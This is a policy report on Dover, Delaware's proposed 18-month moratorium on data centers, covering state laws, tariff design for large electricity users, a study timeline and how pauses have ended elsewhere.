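Delaware's 2026 data center laws don't appear to prevent local pauses. They deal with electricity costs and, as WHYY reported, deny data centers tax credits for creating jobs. Governor Matt Meyer and the state's public advocate have asked the Public Service Commission to make data centers above 25 MW pay their share of grid connection costs, according to Delaware News. A 35 MW project would exceed that threshold, but the commission generally doesn't set rates for city-owned utilities, so its rules may not protect Dover's customers.

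No federal law seems to bar cities from pausing data centers in general. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order seeking a federal law to override many state AI laws, but it told officials to leave rules on data center infrastructure out of the proposal, apart from general permitting reforms. Federal law does, however, forbid local rules that effectively prohibit telecommunications service, and in 2018 the Federal Communications Commission concluded that moratoria on building telecommunications facilities generally violate that law.

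That could matter in marginal cases under Dover's draft, which exempts existing telecommunications facilities but not new ones. A phone company that wanted to open a new switching center full of servers might have a federal claim if the city treated the building as a data center. Exempting new facilities that mainly provide telecommunications service would solve this problem, as long as the exemption didn't also cover rented server space.

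### The legal risks of a permanent ban

Harford County, Maryland, went further than Dover and banned data centers permanently. CBS News' *Harford County becomes first in Maryland to outright ban data centers* reports that the county council unanimously passed Bill 26-011 as an emergency measure, a month after County Executive Bob Cassilly proposed it. The county's argument was mostly about electricity. Economic development official Steven Overbay said one hyperscale data center could use more than 100,000 homes do, which is about as many homes as the county has.

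The objections came from people with very different aims. Jimmy Paquette, a resident who welcomed the restrictions, pointed out that the county already had a small data center handling telecommunications data without trouble. He worried that the bill didn't distinguish it from a hyperscale facility, and that a judge would ask the county to define a data center and get no answer. The Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, called the bill "vague, legally dubious" and warned of lawsuits.

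Paquette found a real drafting problem, but it might not help the companies the county most wants to keep out. A law can be too vague to enforce if people can't tell what it forbids, but courts generally don't let a company make that argument when the law clearly covers its own project. The developer of a 500 MW campus would struggle to argue that it couldn't tell whether its project was a data center. The owner of the existing telecommunications site would have a better case if it wanted to expand.

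Dover's draft defines a data center, so it is less vulnerable on this point than Harford's bill as Paquette described it. The draft is weaker where it lets the Electric Department set another threshold for large power users, a provision that a manufacturer could fairly call vague.

A permanent ban also has less protection under *Tahoe-Sierra* than a pause does, because the owner can't wait for it to end. Not every ban is a taking, since most land can still support other uses and a county may prohibit a use for good reasons. But owners who bought land specifically for a data center would lose that use permanently, so their claims would be larger than claims for an 18-month delay. In some states, opponents of a complete ban could also argue that a local government must allow every lawful business somewhere.

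One legal advantage of a ban is that Harford County doesn't have to show progress on a study or justify another extension. Dover's defense will weaken if the council lets the months pass without doing the work.

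## Using the eighteen months to write permanent rules

If the council kept the terms of the City of Dover's August draft, the pause ends on 12 April 2028, and a developer could file an application the next day. Under the draft, the city must first prepare recommendations on seven subjects and "consider" permanent rules on ten, including zoning, water use, reserving electrical capacity and financial security.

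"Consider" is a weak word, because the council could hold one discussion, adopt nothing and still comply. The draft also doesn't put anyone in charge of the study, require a written report or set any interim deadline. The council could fix all of this with a short resolution.

Dover has not publicly announced a consultant, a study budget or an interim deadline. Hall and Waddell told the August committee that the city needed a more comprehensive study before it adopted a permanent policy, Spotlight Delaware reported, so staff probably can't answer the main questions from their existing files. The council settled this year's budget before the moratorium came up, and money from the next one won't arrive until July 2027, more than eight months into the pause. The council could pay for a study sooner from the electric fund, which should hold about $38 million more than city policy requires. Even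 a $300,000 study would cost less than 1% of that surplus.

### What to study first

The draft lists 33 study topics under its seven headings. The table covers the main ones.

| Topic | Data the city needs | Who is likely to have it | Rule it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical capacity | Hourly demand, load on each substation, supply left after an equipment failure | Electric Department, PJM | A limit on new large loads |
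| Cost to ratepayers | Price of extra power, PJM charges, cost of new equipment | Electric Department, The Energy Authority | A large-load tariff |
| Water and sewer | Summer pumping, spare treatment capacity, cooling designs | City water staff, developers | A summer limit on water use |
| Noise and generators | Night noise near industrial sites, generator emissions and test hours | A noise consultant, state regulators, manufacturers | Noise limits and testing hours |
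| Land use | Suitable industrial parcels, large warehouses, distances to homes | Planning staff | Zones, distances and case-by-case review |
| Jobs and taxes | Permanent jobs per megawatt, taxable value | Kent Economic Partnership, assessors, existing data centers | Terms for any city incentives |
| Technology | How far and how fast a data center can cut its use | Developers, other utilities | Cuts at peak, backup service |

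Dover should first determine how much electrical capacity it can spare, because the answer changes the rest of the work. If it can spare only 10 MW, it doesn't need detailed rules for a 35 MW data center until someone pays for more equipment. If it can spare 60 MW, the main problem is the price.

The capacity figure has to allow for breakdowns. If a 50 MW substation has two 25 MW transformers and one fails, the other has to carry the whole load, so the utility can safely promise only about 25 MW unless it can reroute power from elsewhere. This is why the draft lists redundancy and contingency planning as separate topics, and why the planned size of the Garrison Oak substation doesn't by itself determine how much power Dover can offer.

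Dover can use some existing research on electricity prices. Delaware's environmental agency, DNREC, hired Siemens Energy and Synapse Energy Economics to model how large new users would affect electricity prices and reliability in the state. DNREC's *Siemens electricity analysis* (2026) explains that the price model covered a few proposed data centers and tested how their effects varied by time and location within Delaware. Dover could ask for the results for the locations nearest its grid connection.

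That analysis may also be the source of the estimate that wholesale prices could rise by 80%, which News From The States attributed to an independent study of data centers proposed in Delaware. If so, the estimate depends on which projects go ahead, and Dover's consultant should recalculate it without any that have stalled.

Dover also needs to know whether the companies that contacted it are proposing the same project elsewhere. A 2026 addition to the Delaware Code directs state regulators to work with PJM so that utilities in different places don't count one large customer twice. The section refers to forecasts from regulated electric companies, but Dover could still compare the inquiries it has received with those forecasts in confidence.

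The draft's list of permanent rules includes minimum employment standards, which need care. The city could reasonably require a certain number of jobs per megawatt before it gives a company a tax break, but refusing a company electricity because it would create too few jobs would be harder to defend in court.

### Which new state laws protect Dover's customers

Anderson wanted time to digest the state's new data center laws. Governor Matt Meyer signed them on 26 August 2026, and all took effect immediately, according to the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026). The table shows how these laws, and one he signed in June, would probably apply to a 35 MW data center in Dover.

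| Law | What it does | Applies in Dover? |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 445 | Makes data centers of 30 MW or more supply their own power | Probably |
| House Bill 233 | Makes regulated utilities set separate rates for very large users | Probably not |
| House Bill 310 | Denies state job tax credits to data centers of 30 MW or more | Yes |
| Senate Bill 326 | Limits what for-profit utilities can charge households for optional spending | No |
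| Senate Bill 276 | Lets electric cooperatives decline to supply users above 50 MW | No |

House Bill 445 also covers other kinds of facilities once they reach 100 MW, or 75 MW if they run steadily, according to BillTrack50's *DE HB445* (2026). A company that can't supply all its own power at the start must follow a 10-year plan and provide financial assurances, and it faces penalties if it falls behind. The House gave the bill final approval on 1 July by 26 votes to 8.

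Accounts of the deadline differ. Spotlight Delaware reported in August that developers would have to supply all their power for the first 10 years. The official summary, the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 445* (2026), describes a gradual increase to 100% by the tenth year, which fits the 10-year plan better.

Legislators also appear to have loosened the bill. The Delaware Division of the Public Advocate's *HB 445 Talking Points for Legislature* (2026) described the June version as requiring new, clean power plants inside Delaware, with at least 25% of the supply running before a data center could connect. The Division represents utility customers and supported the bill. The version that passed also accepts power from nearby sources and lets companies buy power instead of generating it. The governor's office describes only "a share" of the power as clean. News From The States reported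 that nuclear power counts toward that share, and that a quarter of a data center's backup power must be renewable, or half if the center opens before securing all of its main supply.

A 35 MW data center would need about 160 MW of solar panels to produce 276,000 MWh a year, assuming the panels average 20% of their full output. The law measures energy over a whole year, but on a winter evening the panels would produce nothing and Dover might still have to deliver the full 35 MW. House Bill 445 could therefore greatly reduce the energy Dover buys for a data center without reducing the size of the substation. A data center with its own plant would also need standby power, which the utility keeps ready in case the plant fails, and Dover should charge for it. If the law allows gas, the plant might be a row of turbines beside the building, so the city's noise rules should cover turbines too.

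The law probably applies in Dover because it puts the duty on the data center, not the utility. Enforcement is less certain. The bill gave the Public Service Commission, which regulates Delaware's private utilities, some power over "electric suppliers." But the Delaware Code's *Electric Utility Restructuring* counts a city as one only when it sells electricity outside its limits. The commission could perhaps penalize the data center but not order Dover to cut off the center's power. Dover could close that gap by making compliance with House Bill 445 a condition of its service contract.

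A developer could also stay below the threshold. A 29 MW data center running at 90% of capacity would use about 229,000 MWh a year, nearly a third of Dover's estimated sales. It would not have to supply any of that electricity itself unless regulators counted it together with a related facility.

The separate rate for very large users comes from the Delaware General Assembly's *House Substitute 1 for House Bill 233* (2026). It gave regulated utilities 180 days from the signing, until 22 February 2027, to apply for the new rates. The commission must also write regulations for the service contracts and design a test of whether each large user covers its costs. The official summary gives no deadline for either. In June, Layton's *Before They Plug In, They Pay*, an advocacy newsletter, put the size threshold at roughly 50 MW, but that figure needs checking against the signed text.

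WHYY reported that Delmarva Power, the state's largest electric company, will create the new rate. The law very probably doesn't bind Dover. The Delaware Code's *Title 26* gives the commission authority over "public utilities", and its definition lists companies, cooperatives and state agencies but not cities. When legislators want a rule to cover city utilities, they tend to name them. For example, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 175*, on customers who generate their own electricity, directs the commission, municipal electric companies and certain cooperatives each to write their own rules. Someone could still argue that a city is a "corporation" under the definition, so the city attorney should confirm the answer in Section 202 of the same title, which limits the commission's authority.

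If that reading is right, Dover's customers will get the protections in House Bill 233 only if the city council adopts them. The council would then both sell the power and be the only body checking its price.

Dover was also more exposed than its neighbors before October. In autumn 2025 the commission stopped new large connections in Delmarva's territory until a large-load tariff was in place, according to the Delaware Division of the Public Advocate's *Delaware PSC Opens Docket for Large Load Tariff, Pauses Interconnections* (2025), which treats 25 MW as large. In June 2026 the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 276* (2026) freed electric cooperatives from having to supply users above 50 MW. Neither measure covered city utilities. A developer that couldn't connect to Delmarva's lines therefore had a good reason to call Dover, perhaps a better reason than Kent County's zoning rules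 gave it. Officials haven't said whether that explains the inquiries, but they could ask the companies.

According to BillTrack50 (2026), under House Bill 310, data centers that use or could use 30 MW or more no longer qualify for certain state business tax credits, wherever they buy their power. The bill doesn't appear to prevent Dover from offering its own incentives, so the permanent rules should settle whether the city will.

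### How a large-load tariff works

A large-load tariff is a separate set of electric rates and contract terms for very large customers. Dover could start from the June version of House Bill 233, whose terms the Delaware Division of the Public Advocate's *HB 233 Talking Points for Legislature* (2026) describes. The first change would be to lower the bill's 30 MW threshold. A 30 MW customer adds about 1% to Delaware's summer peak of about 2,700 MW. In Dover, where the estimated peak is 150 MW, the same share would be less than 2 MW. A threshold of 5 MW would be cautious enough for most purposes, though the tariff could apply to data centers at a lower level.

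The customer should pay for its connection before construction starts, including the engineering studies, the lines and any new substation.

The next part is a minimum payment. A utility prepares to supply all the power a data center reserves, and many of the costs remain even if the data center uses only half. The June version of House Bill 233 required large users to pay for at least 90% of the power they had reserved, whether they used it or not.

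Suppose a data center reserves 35 MW, runs at that level for a year and then drops to 17.5 MW. For up to a year after the drop, Dover would still have to pay about $9 million in capacity and transmission charges based on the earlier peak. With $840,000 for a substation loan, the total is about $9.8 million. The table shows who would pay it that year.

| Minimum payment | Data center pays | Other customers pay | Added to a 1,000 kWh monthly bill |
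|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.9 million | $4.9 million | $6.83 |
| 60% of reserved power | $5.9 million | $3.9 million | $5.47 |
| 90% of reserved power | $8.9 million | $1.0 million | $1.37 |
| 100% of reserved power | $9.8 million | Nothing | Nothing |

A 60% minimum helps very little here because the data center is already using 50%.

The 90% minimum has drawbacks too. A year later, PJM's charges would fall to match the lower demand, cutting Dover's costs to about $5.3 million, but the data center would still pay $8.9 million. It would object, with some justification, that it was subsidizing everyone else. It would also have little incentive to cut its use on the hottest afternoons, since it would have to pay for 90% of its capacity anyway.

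Dover could avoid both problems by applying the 90% minimum to the substation and passing PJM's actual charges on to the data center, including those that arrive a year late. In the example, other customers would pay about 12 cents a month in the first year instead of $1.37, and the data center would keep any savings from cutting back at peak.

Dover needs similar protection for power it bought in advance. If the data center used only half of that power, about 138,000 MWh a year would go unsold. A $15 drop in the market price per MWh would then cost Dover about $2.1 million, or $2.88 a month for the same household. A take-or-pay clause, which the state terms also include, would make the data center cover the loss.

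### Contract length, exit fees and collateral

The June terms required a contract of at least 15 years. For transmission, the 15 years began after the data center reached full demand, which could take up to five more years. Dover should match its borrowing to the contract. If it financed the substation over 20 years but the contract ended after 15, it would still owe about $3.6 million. A 15-year loan would cost about $1 million a year instead of $840,000, but the data center would have paid all of it by the time the contract ended.

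A customer that wanted to leave would have to give five years' notice and pay an exit fee. Five years gives a utility time to let power contracts expire and look for another customer. The fee should cover the costs Dover can't avoid, and it should fall if someone else takes over the substation, so that Dover can't collect twice for the same equipment.

None of this works if the customer has no money. Developers often set up a separate company for each data center, and that company may own little besides the building. Dover should therefore ask for collateral when the contract is signed. For a 35 MW data center that closed without notice after five years, a rough calculation would be:

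$8.7 million of substation debt + $9 million of late PJM charges + $12 million lost on three years of power contracts ≈ $30 million

If the developer had paid for the substation in advance, about $21 million in collateral would be enough. A letter of credit, which commits a bank to pay, is safer than a promise from the parent company, because the parent may be in trouble at the same time as the developer. These sums are large for Dover but probably modest compared with the cost of a 35 MW data center, which can reach several hundred million dollars. A developer that can't arrange the collateral may also be unable to finish the project.

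The tariff also has to cover power shortages. Under House Bill 233, large users lose power before other customers do, unless they have brought new generation to the state. The June terms separated critical equipment from the rest, so a data center could shut down some of its computing without losing its cooling or safety systems. Dover's contract should state how far the customer must cut its use, how quickly, and what it pays if it doesn't. If the city wants to limit diesel generators, it should also decide whether the customer can use them to meet that obligation.

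Dover could copy two other parts of the state law fairly easily. The first is the cost test, which regularly compares what a large customer pays with the cost of serving it. The city could publish the result each year so residents could check the council's work. The second is an exception to the usual duty to serve. As Spotlight Delaware explains, a utility doesn't have to connect a large user without an approved contract. Dover would need to write that condition into its own terms of service.

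Existing employers need an exemption from the new rates, like the one in the state law. Without it, the air base or the Kraft-Heinz plant might have to post collateral for power they have used for years. The June version also gave the commission 90 days to decide on an application, with one possible 90-day extension. A similar limit in Dover would answer part of Parkowski's concern.

### Working back from April 2028

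The council normally meets on the second and fourth Mondays of the month, and the Planning Commission appears to meet on the third. If these patterns continue, the last regular council meeting before the pause ends should be on 10 April 2028. The dates below are based on the same patterns and leave about eleven weeks to hire a consultant, five months for the study and ten weeks to finish the text.

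| Step | Target | Latest workable date |
|---|---|---|
| Council approves the study and its budget | 14 December 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Consultant starts | Early March 2027 | Early July 2027 |
| Staff publish a first draft of the zoning rules | End of June 2027 | End of October 2027 |
| Consultant delivers the findings | End of July 2027 | Early December 2027 |
| Committee of the Whole reviews the full text | 12 October 2027 | 15 February 2028 |
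| First reading | 25 October 2027 | 28 February 2028 |
| Planning Commission hearing | 15 November 2027 | 20 March 2028 |
| Council hearing, second reading and final vote | 13 December 2027 | 10 April 2028 |

The target dates leave four months before the moratorium ends for a second hearing, a rewrite or a lawsuit, while the later dates leave two days. If the Planning Commission asked for a major change on 20 March, the council wouldn't have time to make the change, advertise another hearing for 15 days and vote before the moratorium ended.

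The city can draft the zoning rules before the study is finished because it can adapt most of them from its neighbors' rules. The tariff has to wait for the cost figures, but it probably doesn't need Planning Commission review, since the city sets its own electric rates. The council could adopt the tariff in the autumn of 2027. If the final ordinance still covers factories and other large users, the council could then let them apply under the tariff several months early.

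Delmarva's rate application should show how another Delaware utility plans to divide the same kinds of costs, and it is due about a week before a consultant would start in March 2027. Dover shouldn't wait for the commission to approve the application. The commission has been working on a large-load tariff since 2025, and its final rules could easily arrive after Dover's pause ends. The city can adopt its own rules and amend them later.

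### Signs that the time is being wasted

The earliest sign that the council may miss its deadline would be a failure to budget for a study. If it hasn't paid for one by the end of April 2027, it can finish on time only by shortening the study or the public review. Staff could do some of the work, so a written assignment with a named person and a due date would also count as progress, but a general statement that the Electric Department is looking into it would not.

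By the middle of 2027, residents should be able to read a draft of at least the zoning rules. Dover will have had more than eight months by then, and Kent County needed seven weeks for its ordinance. The city should also have published its peak demand and spare capacity, since the August draft relied on those figures to justify the pause. If the city still can't provide them, the study has probably not seriously begun.

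An extension isn't necessarily a bad sign. A useful finding in support of an extension would list the finished work, the remaining work and a completion date. State delays could justify some extra time for rules tied to House Bill 445, but they are a poor reason for a late tariff because House Bill 233 probably doesn't govern Dover's rates.

Extending the moratorium may require the same notice, hearing and Planning Commission review as the moratorium itself. To be safe, the council would have to introduce the extension by 28 February 2028, which is also the last workable date for the first reading of the permanent rules.

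## What happened after pauses in other places

Dover's pause is less than two months old, so the only evidence on what it might lead to comes from other places. Hundreds of local governments have paused data centers since early 2025, but most of those pauses are also recent, and few have ended.

### How many places have paused data centers

In the most detailed count, Bommarito found at least 222 moratoria in 30 states by the end of April 2026. He collected about 4,400 documents, many of them government records, and used a language model to sort them and extract the terms of each pause. He then reviewed the extracted records by hand. Twelve entries are based only on news reports. The count probably misses small towns that don't post their records online.

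The body of the paper describes the 222 as separate measures "enacted or proposed" in more than 180 jurisdictions, though the abstract describes them as communities that had enacted moratoria. Fewer than 222 places therefore had a pause in force. The survey also covers solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. About 207 of the measures, or 93%, mention data centers, and some of those also cover other projects. For example, Marshall County, Indiana, paused data centers, large solar farms, batteries and carbon capture together for two years.

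Newer counts are much higher. In *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, Davis and Olson (2026) chart Bommarito's data, showing 173 new data center moratoria in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. They put the total at more than 300, which looks low because his April figure and the June count alone add up to about 380. The count in ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) fits the monthly figures better, though it includes permanent bans.

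Other trackers' totals are very different. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that Good Jobs First, a group that monitors business subsidies, had counted just over 54 local moratoria. Bommarito had already found four times as many. He included proposals, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

Dover's pause is longer than most. Among the 154 texts in Bommarito's survey that give a numerical length, the median is one year, and the middle half range from six months to a year.

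### How the first pauses ended

The table lists places where the first pause has ended or the government has extended it.

| Place | First pause | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Coweta County, Georgia | 180 days | Permanent rules before the pause ran out |
| Mason, Michigan | 90 days | New zoning district in less than five weeks |
| Social Circle, Georgia | 90 days | One extension, then case-by-case permits |
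| White County, Indiana | Length unclear | Detailed permanent rules |
| East Wenatchee, Washington | Interim controls from March 2018 | One extension, then permanent rules in 2019 |
| Groton, Connecticut | One year | Ban on larger data centers |
| Douglas County, Georgia | 90 days | Apparently expired without new rules |
| Troup County, Georgia | 90 days | Apparently expired without new rules |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | Six months | A two-year pause |
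| Charlotte, North Carolina | 150 days | Extension to October 2027 |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | 100 days | Two extensions, to June 2026 |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Length unclear | Extension to June 2027 |

### Pauses that led to rules

Coweta County wrote its rules while Project Sail, which would cover about 830 acres at a reported cost of $17 billion, was waiting. About 1,750 people signed a petition against the project. The county still adopted a permanent ordinance in December 2025, within the original 180 days of its pause.

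Mason was faster partly because it wrote its pause to end after 90 days or when the city adopted permanent rules, whichever came first. Only 13.5% of the texts Bommarito studied have a clause like that. A similar clause in Dover would let the moratorium end earlier, as Linda Parkowski asked.

White County adopted demanding rules after its pause. Operators may test generators only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., developers must study their water use, and nearby homeowners get a 20-year guarantee of their property's value.

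East Wenatchee had the electricity problem most like Dover's, although its pause was about cryptocurrency mining. In 2018 the city found that planning for the local electric system couldn't keep up with requests for power. It held public workshops and consulted the public utility district, which supplies the area's electricity. The permanent rules restrict where mining businesses can locate, limit their noise and require confirmation that the utility has enough capacity. The work took up to 20 months, slightly longer than Dover has given itself.

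A utility can also pause connections without any zoning measure. AEP Ohio, a private electric company, stopped taking new requests from very large customers in 2023 and resumed in 2025 under revised terms. Electricity was a central issue in both of these cases, and both took longer than the zoning work in Coweta County or Mason.

The best test of a pause is whether the government later approves a data center under its new rules. None of these places provides a clear example. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because rules that no developer can meet would have the same effect as a ban. Coweta County's decisions on Project Sail would be a good place to look first. East Wenatchee's permit records could also help, since its rules are seven years old.

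### Pauses that led to a ban or ran out

Groton's pause covered data centers larger than 5,000 square feet. The town later permanently banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide that recommends local pauses. The ban leaves out some smaller data centers that the pause covered.

Bommarito puts the electricity use of hyperscale buildings at 200 to 400 watts per square foot. At that density, a data center just under Groton's limit would use between 2.5 and 5 MW. The town therefore allows small data centers but excludes anything close to the 35 MW project in Dover's August draft.

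Douglas and Troup counties both adopted 90-day pauses in 2025, and Bommarito found no replacement rules for either. Troup County was responding to Project West, a $9.7 billion proposal that would need nearly 600 MW. If the county adopted no new rules, it gained only three months, and the developer then faced the same code as before.

Jones County, Georgia, adopted zoning amendments for data centers but rescinded them in November 2025 after discovering that it hadn't given proper notice. It planned to start again. Dover may have made a similar mistake when it adopted its pause, and it could repeat the mistake with the permanent rules.

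### Pauses that grew longer

Prince George's County adopted a six-month pause in September 2025, after residents protested a plan to turn the closed Landover Mall into a hyperscale data center. A county task force delivered its final report in November, but the county still needed more time. The report recommended public input on permits, community benefits agreements, and zoning that would keep data centers away from neighborhoods and environmentally sensitive land.

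In July 2026 the county adopted a two-year pause, the longest in Maryland, to write the legislation. In *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development*, Azha quotes the council's chair, Krystal Oriadha, as saying that she had always supported a full ban and that two years was what the council could agree on. This suggests that political disagreement delayed the rules more than missing information did, so a longer study might not have resolved it. The first pause, six months from September, would have ended in March, and it is unclear whether the county extended it or let it lapse before July.

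Charlotte fell behind on its plan to spend the first 75 days of its pause studying data centers and the last 75 changing its code. On 14 September, three weeks into the second half, staff were already briefing the council on a possible extension. By then, the city had held community meetings and formed a task force. It also worked with the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, on a report about the effects of data centers, but the report didn't recommend specific changes to the city's rules.

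On 26 October Charlotte's council extended the pause to no later than 18 October 2027. The pause could last 497 days in total, more than three times its original length and nearly as long as Dover's 18 months. During the extension, Charlotte plans to bring in a consultant to help with detailed requirements and policy language. Dover could avoid some of this delay by having its first consultant's contract cover draft rules as well as a study of effects.

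DeKalb County, Georgia, extended its 100-day pause twice while it developed separate rules for five classes of data center. It is unclear what the county did when the second extension ended in June 2026. Clayton County, Georgia, and Clayton and Story counties in Iowa have also extended their pauses. Greenwood (2026) reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that Edmond's council voted 5 to 0 on 9 November for an extension.

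Several short pauses will soon show whether a few months can be enough:

- Cleveland's three months were due to end on 16 October 2026, and the City of Cleveland said the council could add up to three more. Whether it did so, or adopted rules instead, is unclear.
- Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August. On 9 November its council debated zoning rules for more than three hours and then sent part of the package back to the planning commission, with about a month left.
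- Memphis, Tennessee, which also owns its electric utility, rejected an 18-month pause in a 6 to 6 tie. On 20 October the council passed a 135-day version by 7 votes to 5. It should end in early March 2027 if it took effect that day.

Memphis is the one to watch from Dover. Its council will try to do similar work in about a quarter of the time.

### Votes against a pause

In May 2026, a commissioner in Calvert County, Maryland, moved to request a public hearing on stopping data center approvals for at least six months. The motion failed 3 to 2, according to Citizen Portal's *Commissioners reject six-month moratorium on data-center approvals after weeks of public protest* (2026). That article is an AI-written summary of the meeting, so its details are worth checking against the recording.

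Residents of Calvert County, Maryland, had asked the county to reverse recent zoning changes that would allow large data centers. The commissioners were waiting for a report from their environmental commission and new zoning text from the planning commission, so the county kept writing rules without a pause. Calvert would be a useful comparison with the other Maryland counties, and it would help to know whether any developer applied in the meantime.

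Maine's legislature went much further, passing a bill to stop state agencies and municipalities from approving data centers of 20 MW or more until 1 November 2027, while a council of officials, energy experts and others worked on recommendations. JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* reported votes of 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate. Governor Janet Mills then had 10 days to sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without her signature. She had expressed some support but was uneasy that it didn't exempt a data center proposed for a former mill site in Jay.

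Maine's bill probably never took effect. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) links to an announcement by New York's governor of the "first statewide moratorium" on new hyperscale data centers, an odd description if Maine's had already become law. If Mills vetoed the bill, overriding her would have required two-thirds of the vote in each chamber, and supporters had won only 56% in the House and 62% in the Senate.

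New York's pause came from a July executive order that stopped environmental permits for larger facilities. A national pause looks unlikely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one in March, but it has gained little support in Congress, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

### How common each outcome is

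The 12 places in the table and the three other counties that extended their pauses make 15 cases. Nine extended or renewed their first pause. Five ended with permanent rules, two of them after an extension. One ended with a ban, and two apparently ended with neither. In the other seven, the pause was still in effect at last report, or the latest extension has ended and the result is unclear.

Those numbers don't give a reliable rate. Bommarito recorded 17 extensions among 98 measures, or 17%, compared with 60% of the 15 cases. His figure is probably too low as a forecast, because most of the pauses he found were only a few months old and hadn't yet needed more time. It is also almost identical to the share of texts that merely allow an extension, so he may have counted some of those clauses as extensions. The 60% is probably too high. He chose several of the 15 cases to illustrate extensions,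 and others made the news because a council had just voted for one.

The 15 are also only about 3% of the nearly 500 places with a pause or ban. News outlets cover votes to extend a pause but may not cover a pause that expires, so places like Douglas and Troup counties are easy to miss. The AI Now Institute lists Groton, Coweta County and Prince George's County as "strong" examples, so they are worth studying but are a poor basis for estimating what usually happens. A better method would be to pick 50 pauses at random from Bommarito's inventory and ask the local clerks how each one ended.

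Bans may become more common. By 4 November 2026, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers and supported tighter controls in 46 of them, according to Greenwood. Places that hold such votes probably have stronger opposition than average. But a council that finishes its study in 2027 or 2028 may find it harder to vote for rules that allow a large data center, whatever the study found.

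### Whether projects moved, died or returned

The broadest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction. In September it looked at about 20 gigawatts (20,000 MW) of planned projects in areas with local restrictions and estimated that only 1.5 gigawatts faced a delay. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) explains that most of the other projects were already protected from the restrictions or wouldn't need the affected approval until after the pause.

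In October, the firm raised its estimate to three delayed projects, which account for about 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, or 11%, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The estimate excludes a freeze on state environmental permits in Texas, which Barkin and colleagues considered the biggest risk to their national forecast. State measures can apply to projects that local pauses don't cover. New York's order alone has delayed nearly one gigawatt, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Davis and Olson.

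The estimate is good evidence that local pauses have done little to slow national construction so far. It is weaker evidence about a pause's effect in one city, because an audit of planned projects omits companies that saw the pause and never proposed anything. Dover adopted its pause before any known application, so the pause could deter several developers without showing up as a delay in such an audit.

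Boise, Idaho, is in the same position. It adopted a pause on "mega data centers" in November and said it had no applications to build one.

Individual cases are hard to interpret too. In Howell Township, Michigan, a developer proposed a $1 billion campus backed by Meta on more than 1,000 acres. The township adopted a six-month pause, and the developer later withdrew its rezoning request. The pause may have caused the withdrawal, but local opposition could have been enough on its own, and the company may have built elsewhere.

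Bommarito lists four ways that pauses spread: developers moving to neighboring communities, news coverage, shared planners or attorneys, and regional meetings of officials. In Northville, Michigan, the community development director said the city had seen "what was going on in surrounding communities" and wanted to be proactive. That is evidence of officials copying their neighbors, which can happen without any project moving.

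A developer may have to leave the region when many neighboring places pause at once, as in southeast Michigan and around Atlanta. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found that bans were mostly in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities were going to rural ones. Developers might be avoiding the bans, or they might simply want cheaper land and more power.

### Investment, tax revenue and electric rates

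No study appears to have isolated the effect of local data center pauses on investment, tax revenue or electric rates. The evidence consists of case reports, industry estimates and arguments from people on each side. Bommarito says his survey doesn't test the effects of moratoria.

He does cite an estimate by Data Center Watch that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects by early 2025. Opponents of a pause could easily misuse that figure, because it covers every kind of local opposition, predates nearly all data center pauses, and counts announced spending, some of which would never have happened. No comparable figure exists for the tax revenue that communities gave up, and a delayed project may still pay the same taxes later.

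The claim that a pause lowers electric bills is equally untested. David Lapp, who represents Maryland's residential utility customers, told Azha that delaying data centers gives regulators more time to finish rules that protect households from the costs. This is a sensible reason for a pause, but only if the regulators finish the rules. Bills in Prince George's County, like Dover's, also depend on regional prices, so researchers would learn little from comparing them before and after a pause unless they could separate out the local costs.

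Close votes could offer a better comparison. Researchers could compare applications, tax revenue and the local part of electric bills over several years in places where a pause narrowly passed, as in Memphis, and places where one narrowly failed, as in Calvert County. They would need many more such pairs, and most of the pauses began too recently for results to be available before Dover's pause ends.
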